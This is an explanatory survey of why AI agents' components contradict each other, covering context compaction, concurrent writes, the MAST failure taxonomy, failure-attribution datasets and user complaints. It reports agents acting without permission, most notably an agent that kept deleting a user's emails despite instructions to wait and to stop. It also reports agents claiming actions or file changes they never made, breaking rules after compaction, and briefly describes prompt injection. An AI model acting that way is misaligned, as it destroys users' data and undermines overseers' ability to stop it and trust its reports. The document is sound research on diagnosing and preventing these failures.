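# Incoherent Action in AI Agents Built from Loosely Coordinated Parts

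## The parts of an AI agent and how their actions come to contradict each other

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file. A program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Most agents also have a plan, a memory, a set of tools and often further agents that take on parts of the job. Each of these components works from a different part of the available information. Their actions sometimes conflict, as when one component reverses what another has just done, or promises a customer something another has already sold. People who build and study agents disagree about whether unified control would make such systems more predictable and better aligned, or would concentrate the risk in one place. They disagree partly because "unified control" can mean at least four things.

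### The loop and its parts

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a good example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes step by step how it works. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each.

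A model's context is the text available to it when it chooses its next action, and every model has a limit on how long this text can be. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the context with a shorter summary so that work can continue, a process called compaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does the same and then reloads most of the material from the start of the session. Until compaction, the context only gets longer. When a user changes Codex's permissions partway through a session, Codex usually adds a message with the new rule and leaves the old one earlier in the context.

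Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, needed a definition exact enough for experiments that compare one agent with several. They describe an agent as four things, (Φ, A, M, π). Φ is the reasoning policy, in practice the language model. A is the set of actions, meaning every call the agent could make to its tools. M is its internal memory, and π is the decision function, which takes the history of actions and results so far and returns the next action. The model does the work of π. At each step t:

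αₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(αₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

The agent picks an action αₜ based on its history hₜ, and the environment E returns an observation oₜ. The program then appends both to the history, an operation written as ⊕. The history starts with only the task, and the program shortens it if it outgrows the context window.

The only input to π is the agent's own history. In a team, each agent has a separate history, but all of them act on the same environment. The other agents' actions and the environment's current state can influence an agent's choice of action only if an earlier step happened to fetch that information. The task is also just an entry in the history, which the program may have to shorten.

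The word "planner" has two uses. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, use it for the model when it chooses the next step from its memory and the tool descriptions. It can also mean the part of an agent that produces a written plan, which many agents keep. In Codex, the model writes and revises this plan through a dedicated tool, and the plan then appears in the context as text. The loop has no step that compares the next tool call with the plan.

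Memory is divided in a similar way. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) separates working memory, which is the current context, from long-term memory, which covers what the model learned in training and what it can look up in outside stores. A fact in an outside store can't affect the agent's actions until some step brings it into the context. The tool interface shows the model a description of each tool and the text the tool returns. If a tool reports success after a half-finished write, that report is the only information the model has about the write.

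A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. In Anthropic's developer kit, a subagent starts with a fresh context that includes its own instructions, its tool definitions and the project's standing notes, but none of the parent's conversation or tool results. The parent can pass information to the subagent only through the text of the assignment, and it gets back only the subagent's final message. Messages that pass work or findings between components are called handoffs. A subagent may read dozens of files and base its answer on one odd line in one of them, but the parent sees that line only if the subagent includes it in the final message.

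The orchestrator is the agent or program that assigns work to subagents and combines what they return. It need not have authority over them. Kim and colleagues treat the power to override a subagent's decision as one of several settings, along with how to merge the results, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when to stop. In the simplest arrangement they define, the combining step joins the outputs end to end without comparing them.

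### Incoherent action and where it comes from

Incoherent action means actions by parts of one system that cannot all serve its task, or that contradict its own plan, instructions or records. A plain mistake, by contrast, lies within one component. If a subagent adds up an invoice wrongly, one can describe the error without mentioning any other component, and a better subagent would not make it. In incoherent action, every component may have done well with what it had, and the problem appears only when one compares an action with another action, or with the plan or record it contradicts.

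An outside attack can also make an agent's actions look incoherent. In a prompt injection, as Shi and colleagues describe it, an adversary plants instructions in material the agent will read, and these override what the user wanted. The conflict is then between the system and the adversary, and the remedies belong to computer security.

Out-of-date information is the source of incoherent action that engineers understand best, because databases have had the same problem for decades. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace it to the way a context grows. A reading returned by a tool stays in the context, and the model treats it as current until the agent reads again or is notified of a change. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) splits each operation into reading, generating and writing, and the generating takes seconds to minutes. In Khan's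 constructed example, a flight-booking agent reads the date 14 June. While it drafts the reservation, the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the 14th even though no component has malfunctioned.

The same problem occurs in shared code. In *Position*, which argues for borrowing methods from database design, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine one agent writing a file that calls a function in a second file, while another agent renames that function. Each agent completes its own task correctly, but the program no longer runs. They also describe the lost update, in which two agents start from the same version of a file and repair different functions, and whichever saves last overwrites the other's repair.

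Instructions can also be lost. If a user types "leave the billing folder alone" halfway through a session and the summary made at compaction omits it, the instruction has no effect from then on. A parent agent may also have the instruction but leave it out of a subagent's assignment. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "context loss" as a system's failure to properly maintain or retrieve stored state across agents, and distinguishes it from "state inconsistency", where agents work from different versions of the same state.

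Some decisions never reach the components that need them. Suppose one subagent writes a billing module that records prices in cents, while another writes a checkout page that records them in euros. The assignment didn't specify a unit, so each subagent chose one, and the choice stayed in its own context. This can happen even when no instruction is lost and no subagent reads outdated information.

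Better information does not help when subagents' goals conflict. If one subagent is assigned to cut server costs and another to keep spare capacity, each can see everything the other does and still reverse it. Malone and Crowston (1993), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination as managing dependencies between activities, which they say includes handling conflicting interests.

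Finally, a single agent can depart from its own stated plan. For example, the plan in its context may read "run the tests, then publish", but its next tool call publishes without running the tests. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, the plan is text inside the history, and the definition of π does not require the next action to agree with it. One could fairly call this a plain mistake by the model, but it is also incoherent action because what the system did contradicts its own record.

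### One item left

A shop with one lamp in stock runs two subagents, one answering chat messages and the other answering email. Each is serving a customer who wants the lamp.

| Step | Chat subagent | Email subagent | Stock record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the stock record | | 1 |
| 2 | | Reads the stock record | 1 |
| 3 | Drafts its reply | Drafts its reply | 1 |
| 4 | Confirms the sale, sets stock to 0 | | 0 |
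| 5 | | Confirms the sale, sets stock to 0 | 0 |

The record ends at zero, as it should after a single sale, so a person who checked it would notice nothing wrong. If each subagent had subtracted one instead of writing zero, the record would show minus one and somebody might ask why, but the shop would still owe two lamps.

Both subagents followed their instructions, but the result fails a test that Lyu and colleagues use, which database researchers call serializability. When agents work at the same time, the outcome must match one that they could have reached by working one after another, in some order. If either subagent had gone first, the other would have found no stock, so neither order sells two lamps. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes software for managing records that agents share, formally defines the pattern. Two agents read the same version of a record, each prepares a change, and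 both commit their changes based on that version, without the second agent rereading the record after the first commit.

The chat subagent might have prevented the double sale by announcing that it was selling the lamp, but only if the announcement entered the email subagent's context before that subagent settled on its reply. An announcement that arrives while the model is still generating the reply goes into the next prompt, too late to change it. Yang and colleagues describe the same difficulty with corrections, where one agent announces a plan and another corrects it, but a third has already started on the original.

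A check is more dependable if it comes at the right moment. Reading the stock again just before the sale makes a conflict less likely but still possible, since the other subagent can change the record between the read and the write. To prevent this, the database has to treat the check and the write as one indivisible step. Suppose both subagents read version 7 of the record, and the chat subagent's write then produces version 8. The email subagent's write is marked "based on version 7", so the database rejects it, and the subagent has to read the record again and finds nothing left. All this must happen before any subagent messages the customer. In the worked case in *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) require a hotel's agent to allocate a room before confirming it. An agent that confirms first learns of the rejection only after it has made the promise, and, as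 Khan notes, it cannot take back an email or a payment.

The shop could also adopt a rule about who gets the lamp. Malone and Crowston list several rules for any scarce resource: first come, first served; an order of priority; fixed budgets; a manager's decision; and bidding. The version check enforces first come, first served. Any of the others would also prevent the double sale if the subagents had to apply it before confirming, though a different customer might get the lamp. Working products already contain such rules. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual for running several copies of Claude Code as a lead and its teammates, describes a shared task list with a file lock that stops two teammates from claiming the same task. The manual also advises giving each teammate a separate set of files to edit, because two teammates editing the same file overwrite each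 other's work. That would not have prevented the error with the renamed function, because those agents were writing to different files and the error came from what one of them had read.

### Four meanings of unified control

Unified control can mean any of four things. With **shared context**, every component has access to all earlier decisions when it makes a new one. With a **single writer**, only one component may change the shared state, which is the files and records that more than one component uses. With a **single authority**, one component or person settles conflicts and can overrule the rest. Finally, every component can run on the **same model**. The shop could have any one of these without the other three.

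Two subagents could have shared context even if they ran on different companies' models, both wrote to the stock record, and had nobody in charge. They would take turns, each reading the complete log of the other's messages and actions before acting. The second subagent would then see in the log that the first had sold the lamp, and would decline to sell it again. They have to take turns because two decisions made at the same moment cannot each take the other into account, but taking turns loses the speed that was the shop's reason for using two subagents. If the subagents disagree about holding the lamp for a regular customer, the log will record the disagreement but not settle it. Even a single agent loses shared context in this strict sense once compaction drops an earlier decision.

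An agent can have a single writer even when its subagents have separate contexts and different models. The subagents send their orders to a clerk program, which is the only component that can change the record. If the clerk enters every order it receives, the lamp sells twice. Adding a stock check to the clerk prevents this, and the check is easy to make reliable because no other component can change the record between the check and the entry of the sale.

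A human sales manager who can cancel any sale gives the shop a single authority, even if the subagents share nothing and write to the record directly. But the manager can prevent the double sale only by seeing both orders before the confirmations go out. After that, the manager can only choose which customer's order to cancel.

Two copies of one model, each with its own context and write access and no supervisor, are unified only by the model they share. Sharing a model does not prevent the double sale. Given the same reading and the same instructions, both copies will probably make the same choice, which here is to sell. Engineers use the term correlated failure when several components fail together because they share a cause, and a common model is one possible cause.

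Real products mix the four, and their terms can be misleading. In the teams that Anthropic describes, teammates run on the lead's model unless someone specifies another. They do not receive the lead's conversation, and several can write files. The lead assigns tasks, but a teammate can refuse its request to shut down. When a teammate submits a plan for approval, Claude Code approves it in the lead's session without the lead reviewing it. The user has the firmest authority and can stop any teammate.

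Whether any of this helps depends on the desired result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent consistent if repeated runs under identical conditions produce similar outcomes, through similar steps and with similar use of resources. It calls an agent predictable if its stated confidence shows where it is likely to fail. The everyday word "predictable" covers both, and both matter to anyone relying on an agent. Statistical work on incoherence within a single model measures something narrower, namely how much of the model's error is variance (scatter between runs) and how much is bias (a steady lean one way). The shop is inconsistent even if its models always give the same answer to the same prompt, because it sells one lamp or two depending on whether the second subagent reads the stock record before or after the first changes it.

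Rabanser and colleagues do not measure alignment with human values, which is a separate matter. A system is aligned if its actions, taken together, serve what the people responsible for it want and stay within the limits they set. It must also be corrigible, meaning that it lets those people stop, correct or redirect it. A shop that sold its last lamp twice every time would be predictable but of no use to its owner. Aligning each part separately is not enough either. Each subagent here did what the owner had asked of it, but together they sold the same lamp to two customers.

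## Failures in seven agent frameworks: the Berkeley study of 1,642 runs

The double sale of the lamp is an invented case, so it doesn't show how often real agents contradict each other. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) set out to count such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* The group, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, collected records of runs from seven open-source frameworks, ready-made programs for running a team of agents. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies. HyperAgent repairs code with a planner and several helpers, and AppWorld puts a supervisor over a set of agents that each run one app, such as Spotify. AG2 is a general toolkit, which the group used mainly to have agents solve mathematics problems. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose assistants. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework, but the tasks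 also differed, so these rates can't be used to rank the frameworks.

### From 150 traces to 14 labels

Six experts first read 150 traces from five of the frameworks. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. The experts described the failures they saw without starting from a list of expected ones, compared notes, and stopped when further traces produced no new kinds of failure. They organized the failures into MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the work.

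Three annotators then labelled five traces separately, argued over their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. They did this three times, and by the final rounds their agreement averaged 0.88 on a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators who nearly always answer "absent" will agree often even if they miss the failures that are present.

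To label traces in bulk, the group gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some human-labelled examples. The model agreed with the human experts on 94% of decisions, and its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. The model missed 23% of the failures the humans had marked, and about one in six of the failures it marked had not been marked by the humans.

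The agreement score of 0.88 also needs some care, because the annotators had spent about ten hours settling their differences and adjusting the definitions to suit. It shows that a practised group can apply the labels consistently. The 0.79 that human annotators reached on two systems outside the original five, with the definitions fixed, is a fairer test.

The o1 annotator labelled 1,642 traces. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 supplied 1,357 of them, while HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus supplied 30 each. The published percentages for the 14 failure modes add up to 100, so each is a share of all labels rather than of runs. The percentages also depend on how many traces came from each framework.

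### The contradictions in the traces

Seven of the failure modes are forms of incoherent action in the sense used here. The most common, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action. In one HyperAgent run, the agent that searches the code worked out how to fix a bug in a program called pylint. Its message to the planner gave the location of the faulty function but left out the fix, and the planner started looking for one.

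Task derailment makes up 7.4%. An AG2 team had to calculate how much a man spent on goats and cows. It found the right answer, $4,500, but then calculated how much money he had left and submitted $5,500. In another 6.8%, an agent acted on a wrong assumption when it could have asked. AppWorld's Spotify agent needed an access token from the supervisor, but the supervisor looked through the account's passwords, and the system used a password as the token.

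Lost context accounts for 2.8%. A HyperAgent component found that its test needed lightgbm, a library that wasn't installed, and rewrote the test to work without it. Later it told the planner to install lightgbm, as though it had never made the change. Conversation resets (2.2%) look similar to an observer. In another HyperAgent run, the planner repeated its opening analysis word for word.

In the example of ignored input (1.9%), the problem was how many more hours a painter needs to finish 12 rooms at seven hours each, with five already done. One agent answered 14. Shown another agent's answer of 49, it agreed that 49 was correct, rated its confidence at 10 out of 10, and then gave 14 as its final answer. Withheld information is the rarest mode, at 0.85%. In one case, an AppWorld phone agent did not tell the supervisor what username format a login required, the supervisor did not ask, and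 the logins kept failing.

Together these seven modes make up about 35% of the labels. The most common failure was repeating finished steps (15.7%), and the third most common was failing to recognise that a task was over (12.4%). In one AG2 run, an assistant correctly explained that a problem lacked the information needed to solve it, and its partner kept telling it to continue. Disobeying the task specification accounts for 11.8% of the labels and disobeying an assigned role for 1.5%. The verification failures are wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) and stopping too early (6.2%). For example, ChatDev produced a chess program that compiled and passed review but had never been checked against the rules of chess.

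The 35% is a rough figure because some failures could be classified either way. The goats-and-cows answer, which falls within the seven modes, could equally be a plain mistake by one model. The group's example of stopping too early falls outside them, but it is a HyperAgent run in which the editor reported a file change it had not made, which contradicts the record as directly as any failure in the seven modes.

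Shared context, one part of unified control, would help most directly with lost context, resets and withheld information, which together make up less than 6% of the labels. It would not have helped with the painter problem, where the agent had just read the right answer. The group lists a single model for each batch of runs, so using a common model did not prevent these failures either. Sharing a process can even create failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents with private contexts, classifies lost history, resets and repeated steps as failures that require a shared process.

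### Whether design matters more than the model

ChatDev's agents play the officers and staff of a company. In some traces, the chief product officer ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the customer's constraints. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role instructions so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it, a simple form of single authority. With the same model, ChatDev's success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. The whole gain can't be attributed to that rule, because the rewrite also told the testing agent to look for edge cases.

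A second change brought the rate to 40.6%, or 15.6 points above the original. The body of the paper describes it as an extra check of the program against the overall objective. The appendix describes a loop that sends the work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirms that it satisfies every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. These may describe the same change. But a loop also allows more rounds of work, which might help even if the checking were no better.

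The test had only 32 tasks, of which ChatDev solved 8 at first, then 11, then 13. If the final version still solved the original eight, then five results changed, all of them gains. If gains and losses were equally likely, five changes would be all gains or all losses one time in sixteen. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the two changes raised the success rate from 89.6% to 90.3% and then 91.5%.

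The group also redesigned the AG2 mathematics team, dividing the work among three agents and letting only a verifier end the conversation. This raised accuracy with GPT-4o from 84.25% to 88.83%. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 84.75% to 85.50%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A clearer prompt raised accuracy by about five points with either model.

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough, comparing agent teams to organisations of capable people that fail because of their structure. Their experiments support the weaker claim that a better design can improve results with the same model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly treats the changes as plausible repairs within those frameworks, not as recipes for other systems. Comparing the effects of design and model requires varying both, which an appendix to the Berkeley paper does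 in 400 runs. It pairs ChatDev and MetaGPT with two open models, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and the much weaker 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama. Each column below covers 100 runs, and the last row adds up the seven incoherence modes.

| Failure mode | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Not recognising the end of the task | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
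| Reasoning–action mismatch | 20 | 16 | 93 | 18 |
| Task derailment | 9 | 0 | 76 | 57 |
| Lost context | 1 | 0 | 46 | 23 |
| All seven incoherence modes | 35 | 32 | 325 | 162 |

With Qwen, the choice of framework made a very large difference to repetition and stopping, as the authors' view would predict, but almost none to the incoherence modes. When CodeLlama replaced Qwen, incoherence failures rose roughly ninefold in ChatDev and fivefold in MetaGPT. Design still mattered with CodeLlama, the weaker model, since MetaGPT had half as many of these failures as ChatDev. These figures suggest that good design prevents some of a weak model's contradictions, and that a stronger model produces far fewer to begin with.

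A later study by some of the same people, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent built with Codex that diagnoses faults in cloud systems, changing only the model. The agent's actions did not match its reasoning in 31% of traces with Gemini-3-Flash and 94% with GPT-OSS-120B; for Kimi-K2 the figure was 92% of failed traces. The agent lost its history in none of the Gemini-3-Flash traces, 7% of those with Kimi-K2 and 24% of those with GPT-OSS-120B. The paper still recommends structural repairs, such as a program outside the model that decides when a run may end, and cites earlier MAST work in which changes of this kind improved performance by up to 53%.

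A more capable model can also be less robust. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises MAS-FIRE, a study of agent teams with deliberately planted faults. When one agent was told to accept another's instructions unconditionally, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness and the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the difference to GPT-5 being better at following instructions, including bad ones. A single authority that is wrong is therefore more dangerous when the model is obedient.

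### Symptoms and causes

Most of the Berkeley runs used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or weaker models, all from early 2025 or before. The exact shares are out of date, but some of the behaviour persists. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), newer models failed some tasks in all three attempts. The largest group of these failures, 21.9%, came from acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied.

A more lasting problem is that a MAST label describes only what an annotator could see. If an agent lacks a fact, another agent may have withheld it, or the agent may have received it and then ignored it or lost it from its context. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. The HyperAgent message that left out the pylint fix, for example, fits "withheld information" as well as it fits the label it got. A trace can also have several labels. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) therefore treats labels of this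 type as overlapping symptoms, and *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) does not treat them as causes.

Successful runs can also receive failure labels. In ChatDev, reasoning–action mismatch occurred at a rate of 10% in successful runs and 15% in failed ones. Wrong verification is more strongly associated with failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports it in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed traces and 14% of its successful ones.

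The finer distinctions are also hard to reproduce. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) compares four recent models with human annotators on a different set of traces, and reports kappas between 0.54 and 0.74 for broad areas of failure but only 0.30 to 0.33 for 20 specific labels. The gap between 1.9% for ignored input and 2.8% for lost context therefore deserves little weight.

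Inserting faults deliberately avoids this problem because the experimenter knows the cause. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a Claude agent worked through a chain of dependent sums while the test program inserted faults into its prompts. The agent recovered from every tool error but never from conflicting subagent outputs or a polluted context. Retrying did not help, since each retry left the fault in place. Many real systems also retry after failures.

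### Finding the agent and step at fault

Anyone who wants to repair a system needs to know where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a dataset called Who&When to test whether models can find out. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems, and for each one human experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step. The definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with one agent's mistake at one step corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow. The mistake is decisive if

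Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several such mistakes, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

The best automatic method for identifying the agent at fault was right in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for random guessing, averaged in the same way. A different method was best at identifying the step where the error occurred, but it was right in 14.2% of cases, only slightly more than the roughly 12% for guessing.

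Part of the trouble was that the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, even a developer could not reliably assign blame from such a log. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failures and includes the agents' inputs. On this dataset, a method for assigning blame identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and system descriptions, its accuracy fell to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspect step raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

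The two datasets also assign blame differently. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it. Under the Who&When rule, the research agent is at fault, because its mistake is the earliest that could have been corrected to save the run. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the system could still recover until the verifier missed the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several failure-inducing steps in one run instead of just one.

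Both definitions assume that agents take turns and that one component did something wrong, which limits their use for studying incoherent action. In the lamp shop, the subagents worked at the same time and neither did anything wrong. A method could score perfectly on either dataset and still not help explain the second lamp.

A larger successor, Who&When Pro, avoids doubtful labels by creating the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. The cause of each failure is certain, but inserting the error leaves detectable traces in the text. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that used only the reasoning within each step. It found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from the two systems that record reasoning. On one of those systems,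 GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 each scored between 56% and 59%.

In that system, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the inserted error. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on its labels scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning text after the error. Another dataset mixes inserted errors with natural ones, which agents made unaided, but it has only 55 natural errors. A word-counting classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found 54.5% of the natural ones. High scores on inserted errors are therefore weak evidence that a tool can diagnose errors that a team of agents makes on its own.

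### What users report

People who hand work to an agent usually see its plan and its final report, but little of the trace between them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents had carried out their tasks. They used samples of these posts to build MANDATE, a taxonomy of 23 categories, then applied it to the whole collection with a model-based classifier, which labelled 6,623 instances. They excluded complaints that an agent lacked the ability to do the job.

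MANDATE gives more prominence than MAST to agents that contradict what they told their users. In 11.5% of the instances, the agent departs from an agreed or expected course of work; one paraphrased post reads, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." In 10.3%, the agent reports actions it never took, and in 13.0% it ignores instructions. The largest category, at 15.4%, is agents that keep running without making progress. It closely matches MAST's categories for repeating steps and failing to recognize when to stop.

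Complaints about ignored instructions, abandoned plans and similar failures fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of all complaints over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions. The share could also have fallen because complaints about runaway or wasteful agents grew.

These percentages don't measure how often the failures happen, because people post about what annoys or surprises them, and most of the posts came from communities about coding or running models at home. To check, the researchers showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which they had encountered. The Reddit ranking had almost no correlation (0.03) with the ranking from these users' experience.

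The users also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. In most of these cases, the user is the only one who can stop the agent or reject its work, and can do so only if something looks wrong. The failures that users rated as more serious tended to be the ones they rated as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). False reports of completed work and drastic actions taken without asking were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice.

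## Single agents whose memory, rules and tool use disagreed

A single agent can also take drastic actions without asking and falsely report that work is complete. Between July 2025 and April 2026, three users each published an account of a single agent deleting or overwriting their data. Each agent ran on one model and was the only component changing the emails, files or database involved, so control was already unified in both respects. Each agent's actions still contradicted the user's instruction, the actual state of the disk or the agent's own safety rules.

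### The inbox deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to go through her main inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, she also told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Screenshots show her telling it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it went on issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her as saying she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

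Yue says the task had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. The screenshots show the commands and her messages, but the lost instruction is her own diagnosis, and only the summary the agent was working from could confirm it. It also doesn't explain why the deletions continued after she told the agent to stop, because she sent those messages once the deletions were under way. The program may have held them until the agent finished its turn, or the model may have received them and carried on.

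Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the diagnosis in *Lost in Context Compaction* by re-creating the task. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete emails, and instructed it not to act until told to. They ran 100 sessions and triggered compaction when the context passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They then sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that prompted the agent to go on but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any session, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 sessions.

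The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, deletions still occurred in 13 sessions. One summary they reproduce had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail and spam. An agent that reads such a summary has a task that conflicts with its rule against acting.

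### Why summaries drop standing instructions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how compaction works in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. After each of the model's turns, the program checks whether the context has reached a set budget, which in most agents is 90–95% of the model's limit. If it has, the program adds a message asking the model to summarise its work so far. It then starts a new context containing the system prompt (standing text that the program supplies), the summary and an instruction to continue, but not the user's earlier messages. The next compaction works from this new context, so a user's rule that is missing from one summary will be missing from later ones unless someone restates it.

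Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent could continue Yue's task from "Two hundred old emails listed, next step: clear them", but it would also need her instruction to wait in order to continue correctly. OpenCode's summary prompt includes an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but such requests do not reliably preserve them.

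Whether a rule survives summarising also depends on its position and the length of the conversation. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long conversations and found that most summarising models kept a rule more often when it came near the end. In one set of conversations, models kept about 90% of rules when the context was 10,000 tokens long, and far fewer at 100,000. Yue gave her instruction at the start of a long job, so it had both disadvantages. Her weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because by her account the test inbox never triggered compaction.

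Newer models do better, but unevenly. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild command-line programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original's code. The first summary an agent wrote when compacting its context omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. These per-model averages combine early and late summaries, so they make a model that compacts often look worse.

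The team also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building by rereading its files, but it can't learn from them that the user wanted one folder left untouched.

A lost rule is not yet a broken one. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain the cheating. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect directly. Each test session stated a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then added routine work, then made a request that would break the rule. Let v(M, H) be the probability that model M breaks the rule given history H, let C(H) be the compacted history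 and let r be the final request. The effect of compaction is

Δ = v(M, [C(H); r]) − v(M, [H; r])

Across seven models, no session broke a rule while the full history was in view, but 30% did after the history was compacted into a summary. Chen set tight word limits on the summaries, which made the problem worse. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of sessions that broke a rule fell from 28% to 7%.

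Chen gave one model, GLM-5.1, a summary that left out the rule, to separate the effect of the missing rule from other effects of compaction. The model broke the rule in 60% of sessions, and in none once Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction raised violations most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points. The increase was 6 points for rules against acts that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number.

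These results concern shared context, which even a single agent can lose through compaction.

### Storing instructions outside the summary

One remedy is to keep rules in text that is not compacted. When Chen put a rule in the system prompt, which the program preserved, compaction caused no extra violations. Copying the rules back into the context after each compaction reduced violations to zero and used about 47 tokens.

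However, the system has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and copies any standing instruction into a separate list, which the program attaches to every summary. The model copied 90–95% of the inserted rules. In a test with two possible answers, attaching the list raised the share of responses that followed the rules from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. A working version would also have to remove rules that no longer apply. For example, Yue's instruction to wait should lapse as soon as she approves the deletions.

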